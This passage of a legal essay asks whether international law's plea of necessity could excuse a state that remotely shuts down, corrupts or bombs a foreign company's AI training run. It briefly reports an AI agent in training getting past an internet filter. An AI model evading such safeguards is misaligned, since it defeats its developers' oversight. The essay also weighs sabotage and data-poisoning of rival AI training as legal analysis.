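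Guinea's case was weak, but Israel had a much stronger one in 2004, when the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building, mostly inside the occupied West Bank. The court acknowledged that Israel faced deadly and indiscriminate attacks on its civilians. But it was "not convinced" that a wall along the chosen route was the only means of protecting them, and it rejected necessity without describing a better route. State B could therefore defeat the plea by raising serious doubt that there was no other way.

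In 2010 an arbitral committee questioned whether "only way" should be read literally. The American energy company Enron had won an award against Argentina, which had stopped gas companies from charging dollar-linked prices during its economic collapse of 2001 and 2002. The arbitrators had rejected Argentina's plea of necessity largely because an economist testified that other policies were available. The committee, which could annul the award but not rehear the case, struck out that finding because the arbitrators had never decided what the legal test was.

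The committee observed that, taken literally, the words rule out the plea whenever any other measure exists, even if every other measure would also break the law. On a looser reading, a state that has only unlawful options may plead necessity if it picks the least serious breach. The committee also asked whether a state must settle for a measure that is much less likely to work, and whether judges should rely on hindsight or on what the government could reasonably have known. It did not choose between the answers.

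The shutdown command and the corruption of the run are probably both unlawful, and either might stop the training. If "only way" is read literally, each is an alternative to the other, so State A may use neither. The Commission can hardly have meant that, since its commentary refers to "otherwise lawful" alternatives. The more sensible rule is that State A must choose the least harmful measure that would work, which here is the shutdown command. According to the commentary, the plea also covers only what is strictly necessary, so State A could not wreck hardware once the chips were off.

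The committee's question about effectiveness is harder. Suppose a diplomatic request has a one in five chance of stopping the run and the shutdown command has a nine in ten chance. A court that ignored the difference would expect State A to rely on the request for its survival. But if the court gave the difference full weight, almost any state could skip diplomacy, because acting alone nearly always looks more certain to work than persuading someone else. A court could avoid both results by expecting State A to make the request first, with the command in reserve, whenever there was time.

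### Asking, refusing chips and talking

State A has at least sixty days, and the shutdown command works almost at once. State A would therefore lose little by spending several weeks on lawful measures, unless the half-trained model was already dangerous.

State A could first approach the company itself. Developers stopped work in 2026 when they found problems. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published that September, that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Later in September, OpenAI began a wider pause after an agent in training got past an internet filter, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. State B would use these pauses to argue that companies respond to evidence of danger.

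The argument is limited, because OpenAI was reacting to its own safety problems and the first pause lasted two weeks. A request from a rival government may be less well received. In the example, the company's managers also carried on despite a warning from their own staff. That would help State A show that another letter to the company was pointless, though State B's government might still act if shown the evidence.

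State A would also not need to plead necessity if State B's government agreed to the shutdown, because consent is a separate circumstance precluding wrongfulness. A tribunal may expect a state at least to ask. In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration (1990), France had taken two of its agents home from a Pacific island where it had promised New Zealand to keep them, and said that each had urgent personal or medical reasons to leave. France pleaded distress, a narrower excuse for officials who act to save lives in their care, and the arbitrators required it to show a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent.

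State A could not validly obtain that consent by threatening war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a roughly similar scenario, in which an American company builds a system that can automate almost all remote work, China threatens a "hot war" if development continues, and the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is slow. The scenario is politically plausible, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty procured by an unlawful threat of force. The Commission's commentary likewise says that coercion can invalidate consent.

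Export controls are lawful unless State A has promised to keep trading, but by day 60 the company already has its chips. Controls would have worked earlier, and State B would ask why State A's companies kept supplying the project while State A's intelligence agencies worried about it. Refusing chips can also cause friction without stopping anything. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in America. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes the aim as stopping Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in those countries. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures.

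If the two states were America and China, State A would also have an official channel to try. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the next talks were due in November. Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said future discussions could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous agents.

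The two governments have followed this up slowly. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had said in a speech that the dialogue was established and that a direct channel would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round due that month has taken place. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by China's account, promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for closer coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects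 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global AI rules at the same gathering.

As officials have described it, the channel would carry warnings about incidents but would not give either side a right to inspect or halt the other's training. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a warning, but said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed for the article, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A training run that has not yet harmed anyone fits neither description well.

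State A would still be wise to use an open line to the other government. The commentary counts cooperation with other states, including through international organisations, among the possible ways of protecting an interest, so if State A ignored that line, it would struggle to show that its act was the only way. If it raised the alarm and received no answer or a refusal, it would have a much better record to show a court. Canada made a similar claim in 1995, when it seized the Spanish trawler Estai on the high seas and said that the regional fisheries organisation had failed to protect the fish stocks. The ICJ found that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether that was enough.

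### Would stopping the run remove the danger?

An act that does not protect an interest cannot be the only way to protect it. One earlier objection to sabotage was that a developer can restart from saved copies. Stopping one company also leaves the others free to continue. If three more developers are within six months of the same result, State A has delayed the peril by about six months and changed which developer it comes from.

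A published model of missile strikes on American and Chinese computing power estimates how much later each country would reach a given level of AI capability, depending on how much computing power it lost and whether the attacker also hit chip factories. The model starts with a forecast of the world's supply of AI chips and divides them between the two countries. In the model, China's share falls from about 14 per cent of the total to 9 per cent by the date of the strike because imports, smuggling and remote access become harder. Losing chips also slows software research because companies can run fewer experiments.

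Destroying data centres alone achieves little. Even if an attacker destroys 90 per cent of a country's computing power, new chips quickly replace most of it, because each year's production exceeds the last. Attacking the small number of advanced chip factories produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but this stops being effective close to superintelligence, when the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. The most severe scenario combines the first strike with continuing attacks that destroy 90 per cent of new capacity every month. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

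Defenders could also shorten the delay. In the model, a government that gives nine-tenths of its surviving computing power to its leading company almost cancels out the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories. A weaker attack on the factories could even leave that company with more computing power for research than it would otherwise have had. The modeller thinks a preventive attack would be extremely difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have to hit more targets, further away, and would damage its own supply of imported chips.

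These results assume that the defender keeps racing and has the money to rebuild, though the modeller accepts that investors might stop paying for buildings that keep being bombed. They also assume that an intelligence explosion makes software improve very quickly near the end. Both assumptions shorten the estimated delay. However, the scenarios involve several dozen targets, whereas State A plans to stop one run in one building, so its delay would probably be far shorter than three years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also suggests a shorter delay, because it notes that progress comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, which do not depend on large clusters in particular places.

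Even researchers who fear extinction from AI regard the effectiveness of sabotage as unsettled. Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI, want the world to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open research questions which methods of sabotage countries might use, how well those methods would work and whether they would cause further escalation. State A would have to answer all three for its own operation.

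A delay can still have legal value if something useful happens during it. Russia called its 1893 sealing ban provisional and offered to negotiate a lasting settlement with Britain, and the Commission still treated the ban as an example of necessity. State A could do the same by pairing the shutdown with an offer of joint testing, so that the run might continue under inspection. Without such an offer, State A would have to argue that a few weeks' delay alone protects humanity. State B could reply that the delay had made matters worse by driving the project into a hardened military site where outsiders can see even less.

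### What the other side loses

Article 25(1)(b) limits the harm that a state may do to others in saving itself. According to the commentary, the interest the state is protecting must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not only in the state's own view. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton 2016) describes the typical case as the breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled" state. In the Danube case the ICJ confirmed that the other side's competing interest counts, but Hungary's plea failed on other conditions. Britain easily met the competing-interests condition in 1967 because it destroyed only a wreck.

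State A's argument on competing interests is strongest if the peril is losing control of the system, because State A can then say that it is protecting an interest State B shares. The loss of one company's training run is small compared with human survival, even if the run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A court that accepted the peril would probably accept that too.

The result could change if the data centre did other work. Its chips may also serve hospitals, banks and government offices, and some customers may be in an uninvolved third country. Suppose the shutdown command disables every chip of a certain type in the region, and a neighbouring state's emergency services depend on them. State A would need a separate justification for harming that neighbour. It could not call the harm a countermeasure, because the neighbour had done nothing wrong, but it could plead necessity. It would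 then also have to show that the neighbour's essential interests had not suffered seriously. A command aimed at one cluster, after checking what else runs there, is much easier to defend.

Suppose instead that State A fears State B's power and is building a similar system itself. State B could argue that the shutdown leaves it vulnerable to State A. State B's independence is as essential as State A's, and Article 25 does not let one state protect itself by imposing the same danger on another. State A could avoid this objection by stopping its own comparable training runs at the same time.

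### Who helped to cause it

A state's own contribution to the danger defeats the plea of necessity, as it did for Hungary, which had asked to speed up the works a few months before it stopped them. According to the commentary, the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral", but this is hard to judge. Two arbitral tribunals reached opposite conclusions about Argentina's conduct in the same economic crisis.

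During the 1990s Argentina attracted foreign money to its gas industry by letting companies set their prices in dollars. In January 2002, with most bank withdrawals blocked and people rioting, it converted those prices to pesos, which soon lost most of their value. CMS, an American company that owned part of a gas pipeline business, won 133 million dollars from Argentina in 2005. The tribunal accepted that the crisis was severe but found that years of government policy had contributed significantly to it. It also found that pressures from abroad had made the crisis worse but did not excuse Argentina.

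LG&E, another American investor in Argentine gas, brought a claim over the same measures. Its tribunal decided in 2006 that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, and found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. Both tribunals considered the same emergency, and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both. They differed partly on the burden of proof. The CMS tribunal examined whether Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis, while the LG&E tribunal said that the investors had not proved this. CMS is easier to reconcile with the rule that the state pleading an excuse must establish it, although the ILC treats contribution as a bar to the plea, which leaves some room for argument about who must prove it.

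The committee in the Enron case also found it unclear whether a state contributes to the situation of necessity simply by being one of its causes, or only if it was at fault, for instance through recklessness. If causation is enough, a state could lose the plea because of a sensible policy that turned out badly.

The condition that a state must not have contributed to the danger could defeat a plea of necessity by the governments most able to act against AI training abroad. Suppose State A's companies are racing State B's to build the same kind of system, and State A subsidises their data centres and tells the public that it must win. State B's company may have taken greater risks because it feared falling behind, and it may be using techniques that researchers in State A published. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high in a scenario where the United States runs a national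 project to win the race, compared with medium where states restrain each other through threats of sabotage. If State A were running such a project, State B would cite those ratings as evidence that State A had contributed to the danger.

State A could say that its part in the AI race was only background and that the peril came from a decision in State B to ignore the safety staff. That answer is reasonable if State A regulates its own companies strictly and has offered a joint slowdown, but weak if State A's chips are in the data centre or the company in State B began with a model stolen from a badly guarded laboratory in State A. The ICJ counted omissions as well as acts against Hungary, so poor security could count against State A.

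A state with no frontier developer could more easily argue that it did not contribute to the danger, though it may have no shutdown command to send. The Commission's text makes no exception for a state that acts for the international community. One might want such an exception if the danger is extinction, because one government's fault is a poor reason for everyone else to lose protection. The Commission was more lenient about distress, where a state loses the plea only if its own conduct caused the emergency, alone or with other factors. It said that it wanted to confine necessity more narrowly. State A could try to make its own contribution matter less by asking an uninvolved state to act with it, but that state would need its own excuse.

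### Rules that shut the plea out

Some obligations exclude necessity altogether. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains that humanitarian law was written for emergencies, so it allows the plea only where it explicitly says so. An army cannot excuse bombing a hospital by saying that the war was going badly. The separate bar on breaching peremptory norms matters mainly if a state bombs the training site.

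Other treaties may exclude the plea implicitly. Many let a party depart from its duties in an emergency, and a state that cannot meet the treaty's conditions for doing so may be barred from relying on the general law of necessity instead. In the wall opinion, the ICJ noted that some of the conventions at issue already had such clauses and questioned whether necessity could still apply, but it did not decide the point because the plea failed anyway. Sloane worries that if the general plea remained available, a state could argue necessity twice, once under the treaty and again under Article 25.

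The Argentine cases dealt with a clause of this kind in Argentina's investment treaty with the United States. The clause allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security. The CMS tribunal had treated it and Article 25 as much the same thing. In 2007 an annulment committee called this a mistake, though it left the award standing. The committee said that if the clause applied, there was no breach, and that Article 25 would matter only if there was one. If State A had promised in a trade agreement to leave exported chips working, a security exception in that agreement might likewise cover the shutdown without State A having to show that it was the only way.

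A withdrawal clause could weaken a plea of necessity. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If State A and State B had an AI treaty with similar terms, State A could hardly claim that a secret breach was its only choice when it could withdraw instead, unless the peril would arrive before the notice expired. The drafters would also have considered this kind of danger, which is a reason to think they meant the treaty's procedure to be the only one available.

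States can replace the plea of necessity with specific rules. After the Torrey Canyon oil spill, they agreed a convention in 1969 that lets coastal states intervene against ships on the high seas that threaten serious oil pollution. The coastal state normally has to consult the ship's flag state first, must keep its measures proportionate and must pay for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. No similar convention covers dangerous AI training.

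### What a successful plea leaves owing

Under Article 27, State A must comply with its obligations again as soon as the peril has passed, and to the extent that it has. If State B's company showed that it could contain the model, or deleted it, State A would have to switch the chips back on. If the company wanted to resume the same run unchanged, State A could argue that the peril had returned, but it would have to prove each condition of necessity again. A shutdown that lasted for years would look more like a permanent ban, which State B never accepted, than an emergency measure.

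Article 27 also leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". As Paddeu explains in *investment tribunals the duty of compensation in cases of necessity*, the commentary deliberately does not specify when a state should pay, and suggests only that the parties should agree on compensation. Hungary offered compensation when it pleaded necessity, and Bolivia may have made a similar offer in an investment dispute, but such offers are not the norm.

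Tribunals have also disagreed about whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still pay compensation. The CMS tribunal thought that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded. The LG&E tribunal awarded the investors damages only for losses outside the seventeen months of the emergency.

In the example, State B's company would claim for sixty days of electricity, staff and rented chips, and perhaps for customers it lost during the delay. The claim for lost customers is doubtful, because the Commission chose "material loss" as a narrower term than damage. It would be wise for State A to offer payment before anyone asks. If it believes it has saved State B's population along with its own, it can't reasonably expect one company to bear the whole cost. An offer would also make it easier to believe that State A did not act simply to hold back a competitor.

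## Whether necessity can excuse force, sabotage or a remote shutdown

State A could meet every condition in Article 25, pay for the loss and still have no defence, because under Article 26 no circumstance precluding wrongfulness, including necessity, can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. The Commission's commentary gives the example of genocide, which cannot justify a "counter-genocide". If the whole ban on force is peremptory, State A cannot plead necessity for any use of force, however small, but if only the ban on aggression is, the plea might still cover minor uses.

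### How much of the ban on force is peremptory

A rule is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole recognises that it allows no departure. The 2001 commentary says that few rules have met this test. Its examples are the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right to self-determination. In July 2022 the International Law Commission (2022) recommended that the General Assembly take note of its separate conclusions on peremptory norms. Their annexed list, which is not exhaustive, again includes the prohibition of aggression but not a general prohibition of the use of force.

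Other authorities favour the wider view. In 1966 the Commission called the Charter's prohibition of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule, and the ICJ quoted the remark in the Nicaragua judgment without clearly adopting it. Judge José Sette-Camara, who sat in that case, thought non-intervention could be peremptory too. On his view, necessity might not excuse even a shutdown command, but neither of the Commission's lists of peremptory rules includes non-intervention.

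Lawyers who prefer the narrower view argue that the ban on force is not peremptory because a state can waive it by inviting foreign troops onto its territory, whereas no state can consent to genocide. The usual answer is that the rule prohibits only force without consent, so invited troops are not an exception to it. This answers the point about consent, but it does not explain why a patrol that strays a few hundred metres over a border should have broken a rule of the same rank as the ban on genocide.

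State A's air strike would be hard to excuse on either view. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the bombardment of another state's territory, and provides that "no consideration of whatever nature" can justify aggression. The Security Council may find that an incident was too minor to count as aggression. State A might argue this about one bomb on an empty building, but hardly about the destruction of a large data centre with the night shift inside. The dispute therefore matters most for smaller operations, such as a raid to cut a power cable or a cyber operation that burns out chips.

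### Ago's report and the Commission's silence

Roberto Ago, who prepared the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility as its special rapporteur, considered small uses of force when he drafted the rule on necessity in an addendum to his eighth report. He accepted that the prohibition of aggression was peremptory, so necessity could never excuse aggression. He then considered limited incursions, in which a state crosses a border to stop an armed band, rescue people or remove a danger that is about to spread, because the territorial state cannot or will not deal with it. These operations are short and use only the means needed to remove the danger.

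Ago left open whether necessity could excuse such incursions, because the answer depended on whether the Charter prohibits them and, if so, whether that part of the prohibition is peremptory. He also observed that since 1945 governments had seldom invoked necessity to justify them and had usually claimed self-defence. Belgium did invoke necessity when it sent troops to the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council debated the intervention without discussing that plea.

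Ago's incursions are probably the closest match in the Commission's work for State A's position. If a dam in State B were about to burst and flood State A, and State B's government ignored every warning, few people would call it aggression for State A's engineers to cross the border, open the sluices and leave. State A could compare this with sending a team to disconnect the data centre from the grid, if it had first established the peril. An air strike fits poorly in a category that Ago defined by its limited means.

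The 2001 commentary says that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that primary rules already regulate. Primary rules set out states' obligations, such as not using force, while secondary rules, such as Article 25, determine what follows from a breach. The commentary describes this distinction as particularly important for the rules on force. On this approach, the Charter already sets out what a state in danger may do, through self-defence and the Security Council, so the law of responsibility cannot add another exception. The commentary adds that Article 25 does not address whether forcible humanitarian intervention without the Council's authority may be lawful.

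The Commission left this question open, and its commentary allows that considerations like those behind Article 25 may play a part in interpreting the primary rules. State A could rely on this, but it would then have to show that the Charter itself permits the strike, in which case it would not need to plead necessity.

### Belgium's plea over Kosovo

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia to stop its forces' attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorised the campaign. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and asked it to order an immediate halt. Of the ten, only Belgium developed an argument from necessity, which its counsel, Rusen Ergec, presented on 10 May (International Court of Justice, 1999).

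Necessity was Belgium's fallback argument. Ergec mainly argued that the bombing was lawful, partly because Article 2(4) protects territorial integrity and political independence and NATO threatened neither. The court had not been persuaded by a similar argument in the Corfu Channel case, when Britain said that sweeping mines from Albania's waters without permission did not threaten Albania's territory or independence. State A is unlikely to do better by saying it wanted to destroy a computer, not take land.

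Ergec asked the judges to accept a state of necessity if they disagreed with him about legality. He defined it as a cause that justifies breaking a rule, in the face of grave and imminent peril, to protect "values which are higher" than those the rule protects. He cited the Commission's draft Article 33, but his definition omitted several of its conditions: that the act be the only means available, that the state not have contributed to the danger, and that the rule broken not be peremptory.

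Ergec addressed peremptory norms indirectly, arguing that the rights NATO was protecting, including the right to life and the prohibition of torture, were themselves peremptory. But these rules required Yugoslavia to stop killing and torturing people, not Belgium to bomb Yugoslavia, so Belgium could have complied with them without using force. State A could likewise invoke everyone's right to life, but it would have to show that this right required it to attack.

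Belgium also had much better evidence of a peril than State A. The Security Council had twice expressed alarm at an "impending humanitarian catastrophe" in Kosovo, and a week before the bombing the UN Secretary-General reported 211,000 displaced people inside the province. No UN body has made a comparable finding about an AI project. Two days after the bombing began, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian draft resolution condemning it. Ergec also told the court that NATO was bombing only military targets and the industry that supplied them. State A, by contrast, would be bombing a private company.

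On 2 June 1999 the International Court of Justice voted twelve to four to refuse Yugoslavia's request for an order that Belgium stop using force, because the court did not appear to have jurisdiction. It dismissed Yugoslavia's cases against Belgium and other NATO states for lack of jurisdiction in 2004 and never ruled on necessity. The plea is a weak precedent because only Belgium made it, as a fallback, and its allies preferred other arguments.

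### Illegal but excusable

Vidmar, in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* (2017), argues that necessity should have a larger role. He borrows the lawyer Vaughan Lowe's example of emergency drivers who speed on the way to hospital. The law could exempt them from the speed limit, or keep the limit for everyone and excuse those drivers afterwards. An exemption weakens the limit, and more people will claim it. Vidmar thinks international law should treat unauthorised force in the second way. In his view, only self-defence and Security Council authorisation justify force under the Charter. A humanitarian intervention without the Council's approval, or an attack on an armed group in a state that cannot control it, is always illegal, but in extreme cases the state that used force may be excused.

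He treats anticipatory attacks in the same way, reading Article 51 as requiring that an armed attack has occurred. He therefore denies that states have any right of anticipatory self-defence. If he is right, State A can defend its air strike only by pleading necessity, which means admitting that the strike was unlawful.

The approach is candid, and it would stop governments from stretching the meaning of self-defence whenever they had a sympathetic case. But Vidmar relies on Article 25 without discussing Article 26, or the commentary's statement that Article 25 is not intended for conduct that the rules on force already regulate. He could answer that only the ban on aggression is peremptory and that the operations he has in mind fall short of aggression. That answer may work for a raid on an armed group's camp, but it is weaker for bombing a company's premises in a state that has attacked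 nobody.

The hospital example also assumes that a court will examine each driver's excuse, which can rarely be guaranteed in international law. Sloane notes that necessity has already served as a conceptual justification for preventive war. A government that expected its allies to excuse it, and expected never to face a judge, might find Vidmar's rule little stricter than a right to strike first.

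An excuse would also give State A little protection in the days after the strike. The strike would still be wrongful, so if it amounted to an armed attack, State B could lawfully defend itself, whatever evidence State A had about the training run.

### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

Britain's bombing of the Torrey Canyon is the best-known case of a state using explosives in circumstances that the Commission accepts as necessity. On 18 March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker, carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, struck a reef outside British territorial waters, between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The navy sprayed detergent on the oil, and a salvage crew tried to pull the ship free, but the tanker broke up. British aircraft then bombed it over several days to burn the remaining oil.

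The British government stressed the extreme danger and said that it had resorted to bombing only after everything else had failed. It offered no legal justification, and no state protested. In 1980 the Commission said that the bombing would have been lawful as an act of necessity even if the owner had tried to prevent it.

State A could use the case to argue that bombing foreign property does not automatically rule out an excuse, but little else in the case would help it. A ship on the high seas is subject to the authority of the state where it is registered, but it is not that state's territory. Britain did not enter Liberia or any other country, whereas State A would have to send aircraft or missiles into State B. Britain also destroyed a wreck that nobody could have saved, while the company's data centre would be working and have people inside.

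The lack of protest is also ambiguous. Liberia may have accepted that Britain was entitled to act, or it may have thought an abandoned wreck was not worth a dispute. Britain offered no legal argument for other governments to accept or reject. State B would certainly protest if a data centre were bombed, as would any country that feared a similar attack.

The comparison would be closer if State B's company trained its model in a data centre on a ship far out at sea, because State A could then stop the run without violating anyone's territory. Attacking a working ship with a crew would still be very different from burning a wreck, and the state where the ship was registered could claim that State A had used force against it. The 1969 convention would not help State A, because it covers only oil pollution.

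### When a cyber operation counts as force

Two of State A's three options involve no explosives, so Article 26 may not affect them, depending on whether a cyber operation can be a use of force. Most lawyers apply the "scale and effects" test, which compares the operation's consequences with those of a conventional act. The ICJ used the phrase in the Nicaragua case to distinguish an armed attack from a frontier incident. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyber operations by a group of international lawyers, later applied it to the lower threshold for any use of force.

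A cyber operation that kills people or destroys equipment would almost certainly count as a use of force, because a bomb with the same results would. For operations without physical damage, the Tallinn Manual lists factors that governments are likely to consider, including how severe, direct and immediate the effects are, how far the operation intrudes into protected systems, and whether it has a military character. These factors are a guide to how governments may react, not a legal definition. France said in 2019 that an operation with no physical effects could still be a use of force, and the Netherlands said it could not rule this out where the financial or economic damage was very serious.

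A remote shutdown by State A resembles an embargo, because the company loses the use of a foreign product. States rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend Article 2(4) to economic measures when they drafted the Charter in 1945, so the shutdown is probably not force. Corrupting the training run is more like breaking into an office and ruining the files, which is a crime but not normally an act of war. If the same operation turned off the cooling and destroyed the chips, it would resemble an attack with a small bomb.

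Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, considered similar sabotage in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They asked whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to train AI so that the resulting systems go wrong. They think this is unlikely to be a use of force. Many people call Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, but they note that no state has done so. They add that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, and that a carefully designed operation might not breach the rule of non-intervention either.

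If Corn and Jensen are right, State A might be able to corrupt the run without needing any plea. But by their own account, much depends on the intended outcome. An operation may be coercive if its purpose is to dictate another state's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Slightly slowing a rival might not qualify. State A, however, wants to end a project that State B has decided to allow, and it would struggle to deny that it was overriding State B's choice. Corn and Jensen also conclude that AI research is in most cases not a prohibited intervention. Countermeasures require a prior wrong, so a state that breaches a rule to stop the research will usually have to plead necessity.

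### Governments on necessity in cyberspace

Several governments have said that states may plead necessity for cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page maintained by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, quotes eight of them: France and the Netherlands in 2019, Germany, Japan, Norway and Switzerland in 2021, Sweden in 2022 and the Czech Republic in 2024. The eight do not include the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are based.

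Japan simply applies Article 25, Switzerland says that it may apply in cyberspace, and Sweden adds that the plea will rarely succeed. The others go further, and some of what they say would help State A. The Netherlands expressly says that necessity can justify offensive cyber operations against another state, and it counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. The Netherlands, Germany and the Czech Republic all accept that the harm need not be physical. The Netherlands gives the example of virtually the entire internet becoming inaccessible, and Germany says that large-scale disruption can be enough.

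Germany and the Netherlands also allow a state to act before it knows who is responsible, since necessity does not require wrongdoing by the other state. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on a Norwegian gas pipeline. Malicious software will burst the pipe within hours, and engineers trace it to a server near Moscow that they could destroy remotely. Norway could destroy the server without first proving that the Russian government was involved.

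Norway's example is closest to State A's position. If hackers use infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation, Norway says the victim may sometimes disrupt the operation even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. Norway also says the peril may be "cyber in nature or not", which could include a dangerous AI system that nobody has yet used for hacking. But Norway's example involves an unlawful attack that is already under way, while State A is responding to a company that is training a model. Most of these governments were plainly thinking of hackers.

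Their conditions are also strict. The Dutch government requires the damage to be imminent and "objectively verifiable", and State A's disputed estimate of one in ten does not meet the second condition. Germany would accept a less grave peril when the interest at stake is more important, but State A already meets the gravity requirement. France says that measures it takes out of necessity "remain peaceful", so its statement does not support an air strike.

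Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017) also allows a state to act out of necessity against a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest when that is the only means of protecting it. The Manual records disagreement over whether the plea can ever justify force, but agreement that a state does not lose the plea merely because it failed to protect its own networks. Lahmann doubts the second point, because governments now accept that basic cyber security is part of responsible behaviour. Lahmann's objection would matter if the company had started from a model stolen from State A.

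Many lawyers think that the plea of necessity is too easy to abuse. In 1998, while the Commission was still drafting its articles, Britain warned that a rule on necessity would be "open to very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations". Lahmann reports that other critics said such a broad exception would favour powerful states. Sloane accepts that the possibility of abuse is not by itself a reason to reject necessity. He thinks that pleas have become more common partly because people now perceive more catastrophic threats, such as terrorism, pandemics and global warming. Superintelligence would naturally belong on that list of threats.

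The secrecy of cyber operations makes abuse easier. A government that accepted State A's argument would also have to accept it from other states. An authoritarian state could shut down a foreign social network's servers abroad and say that the network threatened its survival.

As a partial safeguard, Lahmann proposes that states prepare emergency plans that start with purely defensive measures, such as disconnecting or patching their own systems, and move to more intrusive ones only when those fail. States should normally notify the state where the threat originates before intruding on its networks. A state that had openly followed such a plan would deserve the benefit of the doubt, even if it later turned out that a milder measure would have worked. State A could publish such a plan for dangerous training runs well before it needed one. It would have fewer defensive measures to start with,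 because no software update at home would protect it from a superintelligent system abroad.

### The three acts compared

Necessity is most arguable for the remote shutdown. If the command does no physical damage, it is very unlikely to be force, so State A does not have to argue about peremptory norms. The command breaches obligations that states have treated as able to give way in an emergency, such as a promise in a trade agreement or the duty to respect another state's sovereignty over its networks. State A can also reverse the command, which fits the rule that the obligation revives once the peril has passed and limits the harm if State A was wrong.

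A shutdown command that permanently disabled the chips, so that the company had to replace them, would look much more like physical destruction. Switching off a large data centre all at once could also disrupt the local power supply. In July 2024 about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load dropped off the grid in northern Virginia within moments, and operators had to act quickly to control the voltage. A shutdown that blacked out a city and its hospitals could be a use of force. State A could reduce this risk by powering the chips down gradually.

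State A might also need another state's help. If the chipmaker is in State C, somebody there has to send the shutdown command, and State C may be breaching its own obligations to State B. Lahmann treats as unsettled whether a state that is not itself in peril may assist one that is. The question would matter less here, because a danger to all of humanity is also a danger to State C, which could plead necessity itself, although it might not have seen State A's intelligence about the danger.

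Corrupting the run probably still falls below the threshold of force, but it is harder to excuse because State A has to break into private networks and destroy work it cannot restore. If the operation depends on the company not noticing, State A also cannot warn State B or ask for its consent. State A would also have to use the milder shutdown command first, unless the company had removed the shut-off from its chips.

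Corrupting the training run could even increase the danger. A crash would alert the company, but if the damage is subtle, the company may finish training a model that seems to work but behaves unpredictably, then install it in a hospital or a power station. State A could hardly say that such an act safeguarded its interest, so it would have to show that the corruption was certain to stop the run.

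An air strike is by far the hardest act to excuse as necessity. It is clearly force and would probably be aggression, which necessity cannot excuse even on the narrow view of peremptory norms. The Commission's commentary refers questions about force to the Charter, and no court has accepted necessity as a defence to bombing another state's territory. The most favourable example concerns an abandoned ship, whereas State A would also have to justify killing people who had done nothing unlawful.

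State A's best argument for an exception comes from the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. State A would argue that if the law may allow an exception there, it should also allow one when everyone's survival is at stake. But the court was discussing a state already entitled to defend itself, and it did not suggest that a threat to survival could create that entitlement. Judges who hesitated over nuclear weapons in self-defence would also be unlikely to approve bombing that was not in self-defence.

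A government that believed the run would kill everyone might bomb the data centre anyway. Vidmar recounts that the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese thought NATO's use of force in Kosovo was ethically justified but contrary to international law. State A could take the same position, admit the breach, pay reparation and ask other governments to be lenient. They might be, especially if the company's records later showed that State A was right about the danger.

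## Whether a training run can count as an armed attack

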